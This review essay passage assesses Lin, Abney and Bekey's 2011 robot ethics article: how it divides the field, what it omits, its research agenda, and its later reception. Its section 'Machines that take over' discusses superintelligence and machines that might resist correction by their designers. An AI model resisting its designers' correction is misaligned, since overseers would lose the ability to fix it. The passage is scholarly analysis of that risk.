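### Other ways to divide the field

Other surveys, such as Lichocki, Kahn and Billard's *The Ethical Landscape of Robotics* (2011), divide the field more finely. The widower's bond with his robot is a useful test of each scheme.

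| Division | Groups | Where the bond belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2011 | Safety and errors; law and ethics; social impact | Law and ethics, and social impact |
| Lin and colleagues, 2008 | Legal; just-war; technical; human-robot; societal; other and future challenges | Human-robot, with some of it under societal |
| Lichocki and colleagues, 2011 | Responsibility; service robots; lethal robots; machine ethics; gaps in legislation | Service robots |
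| Lin, 2016, in Beal | Research practices; morality and the robot; loss of skills or interest; human enhancement; societal change | Loss of skills or interest |
| Torras, 2024 | Individual: dignity, autonomy, transparency, emotional bonding, privacy and safety. Societal: justice, freedom, responsibility | Emotional bonding |

A separate heading does not always keep a subject together. The 2008 report has a heading for human-robot challenges, which includes sex robots, but it mentions soldiers' attachment to their robots under technology dependency, and robot care for older people only in a closing note on further research. Its just war heading is more successful because it draws attention to whether robots make wars easier to start. That depends on what governments decide and can be a problem even if every robot works perfectly.

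Lichocki and colleagues divide much of their survey by use. A nurse can go straight to the section on service robots and an officer to the one on lethal robots, but responsibility matters to both, so it needs its own section. They left out unemployment for lack of space and regarded it as part of a much older debate about machines replacing human labour.

Lin's 2016 list includes both the ethics of testing machines among the public and technology that takes the body beyond its normal limits, such as a suit that gives a soldier extra strength. It has no heading for law or privacy, although Lin mentions both in the interview, and it doesn't mention lost jobs.

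Torras separates a robot's effects on its user from the effects of many robots on a society, which is especially helpful when considering persuasion. If a man sets his robot to distract him from eating between meals, the question is mainly about his own autonomy, but the same technique threatens political freedom when a company or a government chooses what the robot encourages. But her scheme covers only social robots, so it leaves out most factory and military machines.

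More detailed lists can also omit whole subjects. Abbo and colleagues grouped 26 topics under eight values and marked each topic as positive or negative, with companionship as a benefit and the loss of human contact as a risk. None of the 26 is about employment or the environment, because their review looked at interactions between people and robots. Three broad groups are easier to remember, apply to every kind of robot, and can include workers who are replaced by robots they never interact with.

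### Concerns missing from the article

The social impact category is broad enough to include almost any concern, but it doesn't help readers identify new ones. Lin, Abney and Bekey say little or nothing about bias, opacity or manipulation, each of which now has its own heading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as do employment and human-robot interaction.

Bias often comes from the data a system learns from. Torras explains that face and expression recognition software can make many more errors with groups that are rare in its training data. A care robot trained mostly on younger faces might fail to recognize that an 85-year-old is in pain. This would be a safety problem, possibly unlawful discrimination, and a social injustice if it happened in thousands of homes, so it fits all three of the article's groups. Other researchers were slow to notice bias too. Abbo and colleagues list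 it as a topic in only four of their 43 papers, none from before 2020. Lin had raised a version of the problem by 2016, when he discussed navigation software that might steer driverless cars away from neighbourhoods with many minority residents and so hurt property values and business there.

Opacity means that people cannot tell why a system did what it did. Lin, Abney and Bekey allowed for robots that follow learned rules, but they discussed errors mainly as mistakes in code written by programmers. A learned system may have no faulty line of code, which makes it harder to fix the robot and to hold anyone responsible. Torras mentions a proposed tamper-proof "black box" that records the main results of a robot's learning and the inputs behind them. This record would help an investigator trace what the robot had learned and from whom, but it might not explain a particular decision.

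Torras argues that manipulation is a greater danger with a robot than with a phone, because a robot can follow people around and its physical presence makes it more persuasive. She distinguishes influence users choose, default settings they can change, and limits they cannot switch off. Such limits may be reasonable for a fire alarm, but they are much harder to defend when a robot's maker profits from what its owner buys.

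Unequal access to robots may also widen existing gaps between rich and poor, between young and old, and between countries, because robots are expensive and can be difficult to use. Torras thinks regulations should guarantee that anyone who needs a service can get it from a human instead of a robot. That right would be of little use to the widower if the agency that used to send his aide had closed.

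## The research agenda and how later work used the paper

Lin, Abney and Bekey wanted researchers and lawmakers to start working on these problems before robots became common. They argued that ethics usually lags behind technology, and that the delay leaves what the philosopher James Moor called a policy vacuum, a lack of rules for what a new technology makes possible. People who think ahead can fill the vacuum sooner and limit the damage.

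Moor had described policy vacuums in 1985, writing about computers. He thought they often come with a conceptual muddle, because people can't write a sensible rule until they agree on what they are regulating. For example, the law lets a guest look around a bedroom and remember what she saw, but it treats a hidden camera very differently, so lawmakers have to decide which of the two a home robot with a camera resembles. Philosophers can work on that question before anyone builds the robot.

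### The genome example

Lin, Abney and Bekey illustrate the lag with the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990. Congress did not pass a law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008.

The example shows that lawmaking was slow, but research on the ethics began with the project. Its US funders set aside 3 to 5% of their genome budgets to study the project's ethical, legal and social implications. Genetic discrimination was one of the main topics, and a member of Congress had introduced a bill against it by 1995. Groups representing employers and insurers then opposed such bills for years. The federal law took 18 years even though people had foreseen the problem.

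Counting from 1990 also makes the gap look longer than it was. The project did not finish sequencing the genome until 2003, and in 1990 employers had few genetic tests they could have misused. The early research probably helped, since Congress had more than a decade of work to draw on when it acted. But the example suggests that foresight does little by itself when powerful groups oppose a law.

Early rules can also misjudge a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. For example, the 2011 article treated errors mainly as mistakes in lines of code, so a law based on it might have required inspectors to read a robot's source code. They would have learned little about a robot whose behaviour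 came from training data.

The objection is strong against detailed technical rules but much weaker against general ones. The 1985 European product liability rules made manufacturers liable for defects but included little detail about how products work, and they lasted almost 40 years before the EU replaced them. The objection hardly applies to research, which is most of what Lin, Abney and Bekey asked for.

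### A list of open questions

Lin, Abney and Bekey present their research agenda as a list of questions. They ask how safe a robot should be, who is responsible for its mistakes, whose law should apply and how companionship with machines will affect people. They don't rank the questions, suggest a method for studying them or propose answers.

This makes the list less useful as a plan for research. It doesn't help a funder with money for one project choose between manufacturers' liability and the radio waves from networked robots, although liability is clearly more important. The questions also require different kinds of work. Psychologists could study whether children with robot carers develop normally, but no experiment can settle whether a son may leave his father's care to a machine. Deciding whose law applies to a robot sold across borders takes negotiation between governments.

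The EURON roadmap had at least made recommendations for each type of machine. But recommendations from 2011 would probably have aged worse than the paper's questions, most of which are still open.

### Machines that take over

Lin, Abney and Bekey left the question of whether machines will subjugate humanity off their list, calling it "highly speculative" and a distraction from urgent issues.

There was a good case for this in 2011. The Navy's unmanned helicopter had just failed to fly home after losing contact, and armed drones were already killing people in war. Science fiction had also shaped what the public expected. The preface to the MIT Press volume, which Lin posted in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, describes people as "perhaps hypersensitive" to the challenges of robots for this reason. Other researchers made similar choices in their surveys. Veruggio had left out robot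 consciousness, and Lichocki and colleagues did not discuss robots that could annihilate mankind, though they told readers where to find such a discussion.

But serious arguments for studying the question early had already been published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) argued that a superintelligence, a machine far more intellectually capable than any human, might become unstoppably powerful, so its designers must give it human-friendly motivations. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) pointed out that machine ethicists typically assume that machines are less capable than humans and that designers improve them step by step within a human society. These assumptions simplify the problem, but they may not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities. If such a machine could resist its designers, they might not be able to correct it after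 a failure the way they can correct an ordinary robot.

Lin, Abney and Bekey's own case for starting early supports Bostrom, because if rules lag behind technology by many years, postponing work on a danger that could be permanent is especially risky. They could reply that people can imagine endless disasters and researchers cannot study them all. Lin made a related argument in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), where he imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of only 0.000001%. An expected-utility calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and he thought such large losses would "break the formula" and mislead people.

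The arithmetic is less dramatic than he suggested. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.000001% chance of killing everyone gives an expected loss of 80 lives, far fewer than die on the roads in a day. The expected loss becomes overwhelming only if the calculation also counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The argument also applies only to tiny risks, and nobody had shown in 2011 that this one was tiny. Calling a danger speculative means only that people don't know how likely it is.

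By 2017 Lin had moved some way from the article's position on superintelligence. He signed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a conference held that January. Under one of them, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, a principle Lin called "good" but "broad". The group's second book on robot ethics, published the same year, included a chapter titled *Superintelligence as superethical*, in which Petersen (2016) called Bostrom's scenario of machines that design ever smarter machines "worth taking very seriously". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a section on superintelligence.

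Heads of government have since taken up the question of human control of AI. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In its account of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi that month, China said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. This doesn't prove that machines will escape control, since politicians can be wrong about a danger, but it is hard to argue that the question distracts from policy when governments are making policy about it. Lin, Abney and Bekey had good reason to leave the question out of an eight-page article, but they should have left it to other researchers instead of dismissing it.

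### Two books and a kitchen

The MIT Press volume came out around the end of 2011. It contains much of the detailed work that the article only calls for, though it isn't really a response to the article, which grew out of the volume's introductory chapter. Its 22 chapters include one on a Buddhist approach to programming robots with ethics, one on a divine-command approach, and others on responsibility for military robots, legal liability, privacy and robot care. Kevin Warwick's chapter on robots with biological brains is a counterpart to the article's argument about artificial brain parts. Veruggio wrote the epilogue with Abney.

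Social impact received less coverage. The book has three chapters on emotional and sexual relationships with robots, but none with jobs or the environment in its title. The editors tried to fill this gap in the successor, *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). Cal Poly's *Call for Papers* invited work on labour and the environment, along with newer subjects such as autonomous cars. Neither labour nor the environment appears in any of the 24 chapter titles, but job losses are a main concern of a chapter on self-learning robots that Bekey wrote with the philosopher Shannon Vallor, according to Anđelić's review, *Patrick Lin, Ryan Jenkins and Keith Abney (eds.), Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). Both books relied heavily on philosophers, which may explain why they covered relationships with robots more than wages.

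The biggest change was the shift in focus from military robots to self-driving cars. The 2012 volume had three chapters on military robots, while its successor has only one with such robots in the title. The successor's first four chapters are about self-driving cars, which the publisher, OUP Canada, describes as a case study for issues from liability to trust. Anđelić explains that the editors also pointed to events since the first book, including campaigns against killer robots and sex robots and the Dallas police's use of a robot to deliver a bomb. She counts robots for medical care among the new issues, but the 2012 volume already had a part on medicine and care.

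Several chapters propose answers to questions the article left open, and the answers conflict. According to Anđelić, Loh and Sombetzki argue that the users of a self-driving car remain responsible for the outcomes of its ethical dilemmas, while Gurney argues that developers are as responsible as drivers. Millar would let the car make some decisions but have users guide the important ones. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that moral duties don't apply to robots, because without conscious experience a robot lacks the mental capacities needed for agency.

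Lin argued to Conn that self-driving cars make questions of responsibility harder. People usually treat it as an accident when a driver swerves by reflex and hits someone, but if a self-driving car makes the same swerve, someone has programmed or trained it to do so, and the harm begins to look premeditated. The contrast is slightly too strong, because a programmer who writes a general rule for emergencies doesn't intend to hurt any particular person. But it explains why a company may have to justify a manoeuvre for which nobody would blame a human driver.

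The group's later projects are narrower. From 2019 to 2023 it studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen, so its work was no longer limited to physical machines. Its project on AI kitchens and robot cooks runs from 2022 to 2026 with $700,000 from the US National Science Foundation. According to Cal Poly, the group held expert workshops on the project in San Luis Obispo in 2023, in Prague in 2024 and at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life in 2025.

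A robot cook raises many of the article's questions. It can burn someone, and if it serves spoiled chicken, a court has to decide who pays. It can put a human cook out of work, and a family that owns the robot may forget how to cook or stop cooking together. The project follows one kind of machine through every kind of issue, so it resembles Veruggio's roadmap more than the 2011 article. This approach is probably better for getting answers, because whether people lose a skill depends largely on which skill it is and whether they still enjoy using it.

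### How other researchers cite the article

In June 2026, Keith Abney's profile on SciSpace, a search site for academic papers, listed 190 citations of the article. The figure is only a rough guide, because the profile's numbers are inconsistent. It lists 202 citations for Abney in total, but the article and one book chapter add up to 307. It also lists an h-index of 19, which would require 19 works with at least 19 citations each, or at least 361 in total. Matthias Scheutz wrote the book chapter, which has 117 citations, for the MIT Press volume, but SciSpace lists it under the editors' names.

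A citation count also doesn't show how people use an article. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Roboethics of tourism and hospitality industry*, repeat Lin, Abney and Bekey's three groups as "security and faults, laws and ethics, and the interplay of social relationships", and change the phrase "from security to sex" to "from safety to sexuality". They don't use the groups to sort the 89 papers in their review. In the paragraph that lists the groups, they also credit an argument about robot morality to a paper on mobile phone coupons, so the citation is weak evidence that they read Lin, Abney and Bekey's article closely.

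Bavitz and Holland (2019) use the article mainly as evidence that the field exists. In *Ethics and Governance of AI and Robotics*, a survey of American writing for an EU project, they list it fifth among 19 works "mostly on artificial intelligence", although it is about robots. The journal's name may have misled them, but their sorting is loose in general. For example, they list a paper by Arkin on armed robots under both AI and robotics. They do not include the article among the 16 works they then select as most relevant.

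Some recent work on the same questions, such as Küçükuncular's 2026 paper on robots and AI, does without the article altogether.

### A survey that drew on the book

Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention…*, made more substantial use of the group's work. They showed people a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, chatting with visitors at a Swiss business school, then asked them to rate their agreement with statements about service robots from 1 to 7. They received 341 responses. They adapted the statements on job replacement from the MIT Press volume, and those on responsibility from the volume and another paper.

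Replacement scored highest, at 5.25, followed by privacy at 5.09 and responsibility at 4.62, but replacement had no significant effect on whether respondents intended to use such a robot. Trust and safety had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.38, which means that a one standard deviation increase in trust went with a 0.38 standard deviation increase in intention to use the robot. The robot's human-like social behaviour came next, at 0.33. Privacy worries lowered intention moderately, and responsibility had almost no effect.

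The result on jobs makes sense, because a robot waiter's customers are rarely the people who lose their jobs to it. It also means that companies can't judge from their customers' choices whether a robot is good for society. But the score of 5.25 measures only agreement that robots will add to unemployment, which a person can expect without worrying much about it, and the analysis kept only one statement on the subject.

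The finding on responsibility is even weaker. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues wanted to test whether people are more willing to use a robot if the company is responsible for what it does, but the statement they report is about applying the law and punishment to the robot. Pepper was also a poor model for questions about autonomy, because someone operated it from a tablet. If the operator made all its decisions, Pepper was not a robot under the article's definition, which also excludes remote-controlled toy cars.

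The survey also shows how hard it is to separate the article's influence from the book's. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues cite the book for the idea of programming robots to obey laws and codes of ethics, and for the reply that displaced workers can put their energy where it has more impact. They also cite it for the question of whether a robot should be a companion like a human or a pet, a drinking partner, a sexual partner or a "slave". The article makes these points in very similar words, but in a citation index they all count toward the book.
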